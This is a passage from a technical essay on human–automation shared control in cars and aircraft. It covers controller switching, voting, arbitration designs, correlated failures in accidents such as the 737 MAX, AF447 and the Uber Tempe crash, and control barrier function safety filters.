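V′ = 2x1x1′ + 2x2x2′ = −6x1² + 2x2² ≤ −2x1² − 2x2² = −2V.

The inequality holds because 4x2² ≤ 4x1². When |x2| is larger, the same calculation works with the numbers swapped. V therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−2t), and the distance from zero at least halves every 0.7 seconds.

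Suppose the safe set is the disc V ≤ 1. At the point (1, 0) on its edge, controller 1 has V′ = 2 and pushes the state out of the disc, so its command is dangerous. Controller 2 has V′ = −6 and pushes the state inwards. At (0, 1) the roles are reversed. The two controllers never both push outwards at the same point on the edge, so the arbiter always has an admissible command to choose. "Unsafe if left in charge" describes a controller's behaviour over time, so such a controller need not give a dangerous command in every state. Choosing can keep the machine safe exactly when, in every state it reaches, at least one of the two commands is admissible.

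The standard result, proved in *Switched controller synthesis for the quadratic stabilisation* (Wicks, Peleties and DeCarlo, 1998), is that switching can stabilise a pair of unstable linear systems if some weighted average of the two is stable. The condition is sufficient because a stable average has some measure of distance, like V, that always falls. Its rate of change under the average system is the weighted average of its rates under the two systems. Since that average is negative, at least one of the two rates must be negative, and the arbiter can pick that system. In the example, the equal average is diag(−1, −1), which is stable.

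*A Piecewise Smooth Control-Lyapunov Function Framework for Switching Stabilization* (2015) states the condition for quadratic measures of this kind. At least one system must make V fall in every state except zero, and the arbiter picks the one that makes it fall fastest. In the example, this means shrinking the larger number.

*Switching Strategies for Linear Feedback Stabilization with Sparsified State Measurements* (2011) also applies the theorem to feedback that uses only part of the measured state at a time. For the class of such controllers the paper considers, a stable average always exists if some linear feedback can stabilise the system.

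Not every pair of controllers has a stable average. If −3 is changed to −0.5 in both, each controller shrinks its number more slowly than the other lets it grow. The product x1x2 then changes at the rate (1 − 0.5)x1x2 under either controller, so it grows whichever controller the arbiter picks. No switching rule can bring the state back to zero unless one of the numbers is already zero. When the two numbers are equal, both controllers push the state outwards, and the arbiter is in the same position as the one in the car.

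*Necessary and sufficient conditions for regional stabilisability of generic switched linear systems* (Huang, Xiang and colleagues, 2010) reviews the theorem's scope. Feron showed in 1996 that, for two systems, a stable average is also necessary for a proof that uses a single quadratic measure like V. With more than two systems, a stable average is sufficient but not necessary, and switching can stabilise some systems for which no such measure exists. Huang, Xiang and colleagues also study pairs that switching can stabilise from some starting states but not from others. They look for the best possible switching sequence, because if that fails, every other sequence fails too.

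Stability is also a weaker property than safety. Wicks, Peleties and DeCarlo proved that three strategies work, including time-average control, which alternates between the systems in fixed proportions. If the example's controllers take turns of one second each, starting with controller 1, x1 grows 2.7-fold and then shrinks 20-fold. The state approaches zero in the long run, but if x1 starts at 0.5, it reaches about 1.36 in the first second, well outside the disc.

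For a driver and an automatic controller, the exception relaxes the usual assumption that one source is always reliable. The driver can be right at one moment and the automation at the next. This is roughly what happened in the 2024 stall tests of SA-MCAS, where MCAS helped until the simulated pilot began to recover. But the theorem assumes that each controller follows a known equation, so the designer can check in advance that at least one of them will always push the system in the right direction. No such equation predicts what a tired driver will do next, and nothing guarantees that the driver will be right whenever the automation is wrong.

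### Voting

Engineers often protect a system against a faulty sensor by using three sensors and taking a majority vote, as Bergstra and Burgess recommended for MCAS. With only two sources, the human and the automation, a vote can reveal a disagreement but cannot settle it. If both brake too gently, the car crashes even though they agree.

A third source helps only if at most one of the three is wrong. Suppose a second automatic controller correctly commands full braking for the car 25 metres from the wall. The three commands are then +1, −2 and −8 m/s². A common voting method takes the middle value, which here is −2 and still dangerous. A majority vote can tolerate two wrong commands only if there are at least five commands, three of them right.

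Voting also suits sensor readings better than commands. An angle of attack has one true value, so accurate sensors roughly agree, but good drivers can choose different safe commands. If one source steers 10 degrees left around the lorry, another steers 10 degrees right, and a faulty third steers straight on, taking the middle command selects the faulty one. The car then hits the lorry even though two of the three commands were safe.

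### Where published designs assume a safe source

Provan and Sohége (2018) write in *Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy* that most work on blending driver and vehicle commands assumes that the two cooperate and that neither can issue an unsafe command. They tested what happens when the human does issue one. In their simulation, one program played the human and another played the automation, and the car had to make a double lane change past obstacles. They compared four arrangements: the two took turns every second, an arbiter chose between them, or the software blended their commands with either the human or the automation dominant.

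The choosing arbiter was an "oracle" that knew the reference path and the obstacles and predicted where the car was heading, but it used this knowledge only to choose between the human's command and the automation's. All four arrangements avoided a crash when the simulated human gave no input or steered on a collision course. The automation-dominant blend tracked the path best overall. The oracle and the human-dominant blend did surprisingly badly when there was no human input. Provan and Sohége suspected that both had let the car get into a bad state before the automation gained enough influence.

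They concluded that the automation should have primary control if the automatic controller is accurate. That condition assumes that one source is safe. When they also delayed the final command sent to the car, every command arrived late, whichever program had issued it, and all four arrangements performed catastrophically.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) also relies on the automation, but designs it to meet formal requirements while keeping the robot's behaviour as close as possible to the human's commands. The paper treats switching as a special case of blending in which one source gets all the weight. Its guarantee comes from designing the automation correctly, so it does not cover automation that has gone wrong.

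Trautman's alternative to blending handles the two safe swerves well. It keeps several possible paths for both the operator and the automation and picks the most probable combination. If the operator wants to pass on the left, the automation's second-best path may also go left, and the robot follows that path instead of an average. However, the automation's possible paths are all safe in his model, which gives almost no probability to unsafe ones. The 2015 paper reports no experiments.

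*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a startled driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. A system that hands over control when the driver grabs the wheel carries out the dangerous command. Trautman's method ignores the driver, because none of the automation's paths leads into oncoming traffic. Blending also works here if a safeguard discards unsafe human commands.

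Trautman gives a second example to show a drawback of such a safeguard. A robot approaches a crowd waiting for a lift. Its operator hears that the lift is coming and steers straight ahead, knowing that the way will soon clear. The safeguard detects only the crowd and overrides the operator, so the robot gets stuck at the crowd's edge. By the same logic, the safeguard in the car would protect the driver only as long as the automation detected the road conditions correctly.

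Other designs rely on the human. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) notes that most schemes treat the automation as more reliable than the driver, and proposes a system that does the opposite. The system estimates the risk of a collision or of leaving the safe area, and reduces the automation's authority as the risk rises. The driver makes up the difference, and the car receives the sum of the two commands. In simulations, the car stayed on course with an error of up to 0.3 radians added to the automation's steering, or 3 m/s² to its acceleration.

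Their model of the driver largely explains this result. The simulated driver works out a desired command u_d and, after a short lag, supplies K(u_d − u_a), where u_a is the automation's contribution. In the test with the steering error, K was 1. The car then receives u_a + (u_d − u_a) = u_d, so the automation's error cancels out and the car does what the driver wants. The researchers also required the driver's predicted positions to stay inside the safe area. If the driver's desired command were dangerous, the car would receive that command too.

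*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes a learned arbiter that gives the human more control when a robot arm has several reasonable ways to continue, such as left or right around an obstacle. When there is only one, the arbiter follows the robot. This avoids averaging two safe paths into one that collides. The robot's suggestions come from a program trained on 24,000 computed collision-free motions.

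The arbiter can output any movement, so the argument about choosing does not strictly apply to it. But it learned from rewards, which included +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting an obstacle, and a penalty for departing from the human's command at a decision point. The −10 discourages collisions but does not rule them out. If the human steers straight at an obstacle at a decision point, the arbiter can avoid the collision penalty only by incurring the penalty for departing from the command.

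In a more recent design, *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025), the arbiter is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. OpenAI's o3 model receives three images from a car's front camera, taken half a second apart, with a written description of the driver's actions and the automation's plan. It infers what the driver is trying to do, then picks the driver's plan or the automation's, or proposes an alternative. The plans are broad, such as stopping, slowing down or changing lanes, and ordinary software turns them into steering and braking.

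The researchers tested the arbiter with a mock driver whose plan was correct in 75%, 50% or 25% of cases. A correct plan avoids collisions and completes the route.

| Mock driver correct | Correct driver plans accepted | Accepted driver plans that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 88% | 93% |
| 25% | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The arbiter never rejected a good plan from the driver, but with the least reliable driver, a fifth of the plans it accepted were bad. These scores measure how well the arbiter judges the driver. Rejecting a bad plan seems to count as a success even if the automation's plan is also bad. The paper reports no results for cases where both plans were bad.

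In a separate test on 180 simulated driving scenarios, the system asked for human input when the automation seemed uncertain. Human corrections reduced the number of scenarios with collisions from 83 (46.1%) to 70 (38.9%). The paper doesn't report in how many of the remaining 70 the human's input was also wrong, or in how many the system didn't ask for input because the automation was wrong but didn't seem uncertain.

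The option to propose an alternative goes beyond choosing between the two commands. In one example, the driver steers left around an open car door while traffic approaches, and the model merges the driver's plan with the automation's more cautious one. Merging plans is more flexible than averaging numbers. If the driver brakes correctly but steers badly, and the automation does the reverse, combining the driver's braking with the automation's steering could produce a safe command from two dangerous ones.

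So a model of this kind could in principle find a safe plan when neither the driver nor the automation has. A stronger model than o3 would probably find one more often. But guaranteeing safety would require checking that the new plan is admissible before the car follows it, which Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work.

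## Why humans and automation fail at the same time

Choosing and blending lose their guarantee only when both commands are dangerous. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the probability of this only if the failures are *independent*, meaning that one makes the other neither more nor less likely. Accident investigations describe several ways in which a failure of either the human or the automation makes a failure of the other more likely, so a small product doesn't show that joint failures are too rare to design for.

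### How dependence changes the estimate

Suppose, as an invented example, that the automation gives a dangerous command on 1 trip in 1,000 and the human fails to correct it 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both occur on 1 trip in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001).

Now suppose that a tenth of the automation's failures also mislead the human, who then always fails. In the other nine-tenths, the human still fails one time in 100. The probability that both fail is

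0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109,

or about 11 in 100,000. A fleet that makes 10 million trips a year would have 1,090 double failures instead of 100, although the automation fails no more often than before.

Nearly all of these double failures come from the faults that mislead the human, so making the human more reliable in general does little to prevent them. The table gives double failures per 100,000 trips.

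| Share of automation failures that mislead the human | Human otherwise fails 1 time in 100 | Human otherwise fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 30% | 30.7 | 30.1 |

Making the human's own errors ten times rarer cuts double failures tenfold if no fault misleads the human, but by only about 7% if a tenth of the faults mislead the human.

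Dependence between human and automation failures can also lower the estimated probability that both fail at once. If the automation detects its own fault and sounds an alarm, the human may be more alert than usual during the fault.

### A test of independence with 27 programs

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption directly. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method's designers predict high reliability by multiplying the versions' failure rates, which assumes the versions fail independently.

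In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

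Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 127 tests. Instead, more than one failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Shared faults also occurred between programs from different universities, so similar teaching doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder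 for everyone.

They warn that the result may not extend even to other programs. A human and an automatic controller differ much more than 27 student programs do, so they probably share fewer mistakes in reasoning. But the programs all received correct input, and none received another's output. A pilot and an autopilot can share a false sensor reading, and the pilot can be influenced by seeing what the autopilot is doing. The tenfold excess may therefore be too high or too low for a human and a machine. The experiment is a good reason not to assume independence, but it gives no figure to use instead.

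Testing is unlikely to supply that figure for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption where failures must be extremely rare. If double failures occur at a rate of one per billion hours, observing one would take an average of more than 100,000 years of testing on one machine, or a shorter test on a correspondingly large number of machines.

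The question also matters for designs that add a second automatic controller so that three sources can vote. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting again with multiple versions of a program because language models have made them easy to write. If one model writes all the versions, they could well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

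### One fault that misleads both

On the 737 MAX, the false angle-of-attack reading that activated MCAS also set off cockpit warnings, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of an approaching stall. Separate alerts appeared because the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. On the Ethiopian flight, where the left sensor showed 74.5 degrees, 59 more than the right, a general caution alert also came on.

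The pilots did not lower the nose in response to the false stall warning, but they had to recognize a runaway stabilizer while most of the warnings indicated other problems. The NTSB notes that multiple alerts increase pilots' workload and can make it harder to identify the right procedure. Neither of the crews that crashed went straight to the runaway stabilizer procedure.

A crew can survive such a fault. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had the same kinds of alerts and landed safely after working through three checklists. Two of these three flights crashed, which hardly supports a human failure rate of one in 100, although three flights are far too few for an estimate and investigators studied them because of the crashes.

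### Automation that gives the human bad advice

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand without the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall.

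The aircraft also had a *flight director*, which displays crossbars that show the pilot how to steer but does not move the controls. Once disconnected, the autopilot stayed off unless the crew switched it on again, but the crossbars disappeared and came back by themselves as the speed measurements changed. They came back four seconds before the main stall warning, in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and showed a slight nose-up command. The pilot's own nose-up input then raised the angle of attack and triggered the warning. Nine seconds later he was still climbing, and the BEA concluded that by then only a nose-down input could have brought the aircraft back within its flight limits.

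The BEA thinks the crossbars probably influenced the pilot. Disappearing and returning made them more credible, because a display that vanishes when its data are bad seems trustworthy when it reappears. They may also have led him to doubt the stall warning. But he had other reasons for confusion. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning, and he may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. The crew did not switch off the flight director, although the procedure for unreliable airspeed called for it.

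The stall warning later became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stopped. If the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose, which was wrong but silenced the warning.

When the crossbars came back, the pilot's command and the flight director's were both nose-up. An arbiter comparing them would have detected no conflict and had no nose-down command to choose.

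### A human who relies on failing automation

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to intervene in emergencies. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, the same speed as the car in the wall example. The table follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

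| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | has not yet detected the pedestrian | looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | looking down |
| 1.2 | recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | looking down |
| 1 | still suppressing braking | looks up |
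| 0.2 | sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | disengages when the operator steers | takes the wheel |

Every time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

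Uber had included the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s². Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, leaving the operator to prevent the collision.

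The operator, meanwhile, was relying on the car to drive itself. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB describes such distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

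Her inattention began before the system first detected the pedestrian, so this failure of the automation did not cause it. Multiplying the two failure rates could be correct here, but only with the right rate for the human. If every glance at the console counts as a failure, she would be unprepared for about one in three of the automation's errors. A rate measured in people driving the car themselves would not capture this.

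About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. She could cope with a failure that the automation detected and announced, but in the crash itself it announced nothing until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and because the brake module had no way to choose between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly by giving her time to get out of the car's path. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

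Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real figure could be lower. Still, the simulation suggests that the crash was probably avoidable while neither the operator nor Uber's system was braking. Volvo's emergency braking was already installed in the car and could have given the missing brake command. After the crash, Uber changed its cars so that Volvo's emergency braking remained available while Uber's system was driving.

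### Automation that carries out a dangerous order

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. About half a minute later, the co-pilot changed the altitude selected on the autopilot from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. The autopilot began the descent one second later. The BEA's *Final Report Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) concludes that he did this intentionally. He kept the cockpit door locked, and the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board.

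The autopilot stayed engaged throughout and worked as designed. Its commands were dangerous because it was following the co-pilot's dangerous order. An autopilot would follow an order just as precisely if a pilot selected the wrong altitude by mistake. In a design like this, if the human gives a dangerous order, the probability that the automation gives a dangerous command is close to 1. The probability that both are dangerous is therefore close to the probability that the human gives such an order, and the automation's reliability hardly affects it.

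One system on board, the ground proximity warning, did detect the danger. It sounded a "pull up" alarm for the last 25 seconds, but it could not change the plane's course, and the only person in the cockpit was the co-pilot who had ordered the descent.

### Counting on the human in safety assessments

In aviation, assessors class each possible failure by the severity of its effects, and the class determines how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training are. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement of the stabilizer, act immediately, and need no exceptional skill or strength. This assumption about pilots lowered the standard that MCAS had to meet.

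Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but its engineers produced the failure by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating the false sensor reading behind it. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but the control column didn't shake and they got no alerts about airspeed or altitude. The test left out the effects through which one fault can make both MCAS and the crew fail.

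Based on the preliminary accident reports, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included requiring manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could produce, developing validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and setting standards for displays that identify the most urgent problem. The NTSB also noted that in 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found the available methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

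Airbus, the airline and the authorities made a similar assumption before the Air France crash. They knew that ice could block the airspeed probes, but considered the risk under control partly because a procedure for unreliable airspeed existed. Crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply that procedure. Other crews had also dismissed stall warnings as false. The BEA therefore thought that other crews might also fail to respond to the first brief warning, as the Air France crew had.

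The car industry rates the human's expected contribution separately. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, assessors rate each hazard on the severity of possible injuries, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters), and *controllability*. Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other road users can avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% can, and C3 if fewer can. Together, the three ratings determine how rigorous the development must be, usually on a scale from A to D (strictest). For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, C3 leads to D, C2 to C, and C1 to B.

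In the invented example, the human corrects the automation 99 times in 100, which corresponds to C1. If a tenth of the automation's failures also mislead the human, the success rate falls to 89.1%, or C3. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, the required level would rise from B to D. Assessors who test drivers on the malfunction alone, as Boeing tested pilots, would miss this difference.

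### What regulators have changed

The FAA (2024) revised its certification rules for system safety assessments, effective 26 September 2024, to make them more comprehensive and consistent. The FAA's *N 8110.120*, an interim policy notice under a 2020 aircraft certification law, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The law also requires the FAA to check at several milestones whether changes during certification have made a system novel or unusual. These checks address part of what happened with MCAS. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development, then reassessed the hazards and left their classification unchanged.

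Guidance on pilot response has taken longer. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA was targeting the end of 2025 for revised guidance on determining pilot reaction times in failure scenarios. In December 2025, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association published *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*, a guide to choosing pilots for such tests.

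More realistic tests should reveal more of the faults that confuse a crew, as long as the simulator reproduces every alert those faults would cause. Using a more realistic reaction time helps less, because it accounts for a pilot who gives the right command late but not for one who gives the wrong command because the fault confused them.

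## Safety filters that compute their own command

When a single fault misleads both the driver and the automation, a safety filter can still supply a safe command. The filter sits between the two sources and the actuators, passes admissible commands unchanged and replaces each dangerous one with the nearest admissible command. In symbols, it sends

u* = the member of A(x) closest to u_req,

where u_req is the requested command, which may be the driver's, the automation's or a blend of the two. The output belongs to A(x), the set of admissible commands, whatever the request was. The request only influences which member of A(x) the machine receives, so two dangerous commands are no harder to handle than one.

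*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) accordingly describes such a filter as usable with any reference command. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) also treat filters as independent of the controller whose commands they check.

A(x) is difficult to find quickly enough. Whether a command is admissible depends on what the machine can still do afterwards, and a filter may have only a few milliseconds to decide.

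### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

A *control barrier function* reduces this question about the future to a test on the present. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside a chosen set and zero on its edge. For the car approaching the wall, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/16,

the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, h is 5 metres. The car can still stop as long as h is not negative, so the filter has to control how h changes. Since d′ = −v and v′ = u,

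h′ = −v − vu/8.

The filter could require that h never fall. For a moving car, h′ ≥ 0 means u ≤ −8, so the car would have to brake fully as soon as it moved, even a kilometre from the wall. Alternatively, the filter could require h′ ≥ 0 only at the edge of the set, where h = 0. Nagumo's theorem shows that this is enough to keep the state inside the set. But the filter then does nothing until h reaches 0, brakes fully, and may switch rapidly between the driver's command and its own.

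Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition between these two:

h′ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. (More generally, the right-hand side can be any function that decreases steadily as h grows and is zero at h = 0.) The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero.

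The proof that this works is short. The rate of change of h·e^(αt) is (h′ + αh)e^(αt), which the condition keeps at zero or above. So h·e^(αt) never falls below its starting value h(0), and

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If h starts positive, it stays positive.

For the car, the condition becomes −v − vu/8 ≥ −αh, or

u ≤ 8αh/v − 8.

With v = 20, h = 5 and α = 1 per second, this gives u ≤ 2 − 8 = −6 m/s². The filter passes on any request of −6 m/s² or lower and replaces any higher request with −6 m/s².

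| Request | Acceleration requested | h′ if the car obeyed | Filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's command | +1 m/s² | −22.5 m/s | −6 m/s² |
| Average with equal weights | −0.5 m/s² | −18.75 m/s | −6 m/s² |
| Automation's command | −2 m/s² | −15 m/s | −6 m/s² |
| Harder braking | −7 m/s² | −2.5 m/s | −7 m/s² |

No arbiter or average could have produced −6 from +1 and −2. If the driver keeps requesting +1, the car slows down, then creeps towards the wall more and more slowly without touching it.

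The choice of α determines how early the filter steps in. The next table gives the highest acceleration it allows at 20 m/s.

| Distance to the wall | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | −4 m/s² | 0 | +8 m/s² |
| 35 m | −6 m/s² | −4 m/s² | 0 |
| 30 m | −7 m/s² | −6 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

If a driver requests +1 at this speed, the filter first intervenes 70 metres from the wall when α is 0.5, but only at about 36 metres when α is 2. A small α therefore makes the filter correct early and gently, which a good driver may find unnecessary, while a large α makes it wait longer and then brake hard.

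The proof also assumes that the condition holds at every instant, which may not be true when each command lasts for a fixed time. At 30 metres, −6 m/s² is safe even if it lasts a full second, because the car is then 13 metres from the wall at 14 m/s and needs 12.25 metres to stop. But at 50 metres, the same formula with α = 1 allows +2 m/s². After one second at that acceleration, the car has 29 metres left and needs 30.25 metres to stop. To prevent this, the filter has to update more often, use a smaller α or add a margin.

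### Machines with more than one command

The car has a single command, so the nearest allowed value is easy to find. In general, the filter solves a small optimisation problem each time a request arrives:

minimise ‖u − u_req‖² over all u in U, subject to h′(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

For many machines, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, x′ = f(x) + B(x)u. The condition on h′ is then a linear inequality in u, and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

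A filter for a drifting car is an example with two commands. When a car drifts, its rear tyres slide sideways while the driver steers against the slide, and beyond a certain point no steering can prevent a spin. In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues describe that point by how fast the car is turning and the angle between the direction it faces and the direction it moves. They fitted an ellipse inside the set of combinations from which the car can recover, and chose h to be positive within the ellipse.

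The filter's commands, the rates at which steering and wheel torque change, appear in h″, the rate of change of h′, but not in h′ itself, so the researchers used a condition of the form h″ + p₁h′ + p₀h ≥ 0. The same would happen with the wall if the designer chose h = d, because h′ would then be −v, and the brakes cannot change the speed instantly.

In one simulation, the driver started a drift with 856 newton metres of torque, too much for the car to hold the slide. The filter cut the torque by up to 678 newton metres and changed the steering by the equivalent of almost two full turns of the steering wheel. It took 39 microseconds on average to compute each command. The researchers then tested the filter in a real electric car, with a human driver on a closed course, and it kept the car within the safe region even in extreme drifting.

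When the machine can pass an obstacle on either side, A(x) consists of separate parts, so the filter needs a different optimisation. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) adds yes-or-no variables that determine which side of each obstacle the machine must stay on, and requires at least one side to apply. The optimisation selects the side that changes the user's command least.

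A car can pass the broken-down lorry by steering between 6 and 14 degrees to either side. The nearest safe command is 6 degrees left if the driver steers 2 degrees left, and 14 degrees left if the driver steers 20 degrees left. The filter never averages the left and right options, which would steer the car into the lorry. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables, but Chaubey and colleagues keep it manageable by planning only one step ahead.

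They tested this filter with 66 people in a simulated environment and report lower workload, more trust and better performance, with no loss of safety. These results are relevant to whether people would leave such a filter on.

### Computing the recoverable set

The formula d − v²/16 came from a stopping-distance calculation simple enough to do by hand. Most machines have no such formula, so the designer has to either guess a function h and prove that it works, or compute the recoverable set numerically using *reachability analysis*.

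It starts with a grid of states and a margin ℓ(x) for each one, such as the distance to the wall. The computer then looks one step ahead from every grid point, tries the available commands, and records the best outcome:

V_new(x) = the smaller of ℓ(x) and max over u of V_old(next state from x under u).

V starts equal to ℓ. After n rounds, it gives the smallest margin over the next n steps if the machine uses the best commands. When further rounds no longer change V, the states with V ≥ 0 form the recoverable set. To allow for gusts or other disturbances, the computer assumes the worst disturbance for each command before it picks the best command.

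For the car, the best command is always full braking, and the car is closest to the wall when it stops. V is therefore d − v²/16, the same barrier function as before. A filter can leave the request alone until V is almost zero and then apply the best command, or it can limit how fast V falls. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) note that filters built on precomputed sets usually take the first approach. Their paper, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, converts such a set into a barrier function so that the designer can adjust how early the filter acts.

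The main obstacle is the size of the grid. With 100 values per state variable, the car's two variables need 100² = 10,000 grid points. Four variables need 100 million and six need a trillion, and the computer must revisit every point in every round. A rigid aircraft has at least twelve variables (three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation), which would need 10²⁴ points. Even a coarser grid with only ten values per variable would need a trillion points for twelve variables, and it would locate the edge of the set very imprecisely.

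This obstacle also led Curran and colleagues to call a full map of an aircraft's states intractable. Designers get around it by accepting other limitations. The drifting filter uses an ellipse smaller than the true recoverable set, so it sometimes intervenes when the driver could still have recovered. Chaubey and colleagues assume that the machine's equations are linear, so they can compute suitable sets in advance with a direct formula instead of a grid. Another option is to store a backup manoeuvre and check only that it still works.

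### What the guarantee assumes

A filter's proof says nothing about the driver or the automation. It does depend on several facts about the machine and the filter.

The filter's model of the machine has to be correct, or wrong only within limits the designer has allowed for. Suppose rain halves the car's braking to 4 m/s², so that it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At 60 metres from the wall the car can still stop, and a filter with the right model would require braking of at least 2 m/s². A filter that still assumes 8 m/s² computes a margin of 35 metres and lets the driver accelerate at 1 m/s². Within about 0.4 seconds, the car can no longer stop in time, but the filter will intervene only when the wall is much closer.

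Robust filters allow for errors up to a stated size. Chaubey and colleagues require the next state to stay inside the safe set for every disturbance within a known bound. On a car, a designer could assume a maximum braking deceleration of 4 m/s² at all times, which is safe in rain but makes the filter brake much earlier than necessary on a dry road.

In *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay-Compensated Safety Filtering*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) place a filter on board a vehicle that a remote driver controls. They combine the barrier function with one component that compensates for the communication delay and another that estimates disturbances. Delay made all four of Provan and Sohége's shared-control arrangements fail, so a filter that ignored it could well fail too.

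The filter also needs a true estimate of the state, because it computes h from measurements, and a wrong distance produces a wrong limit.

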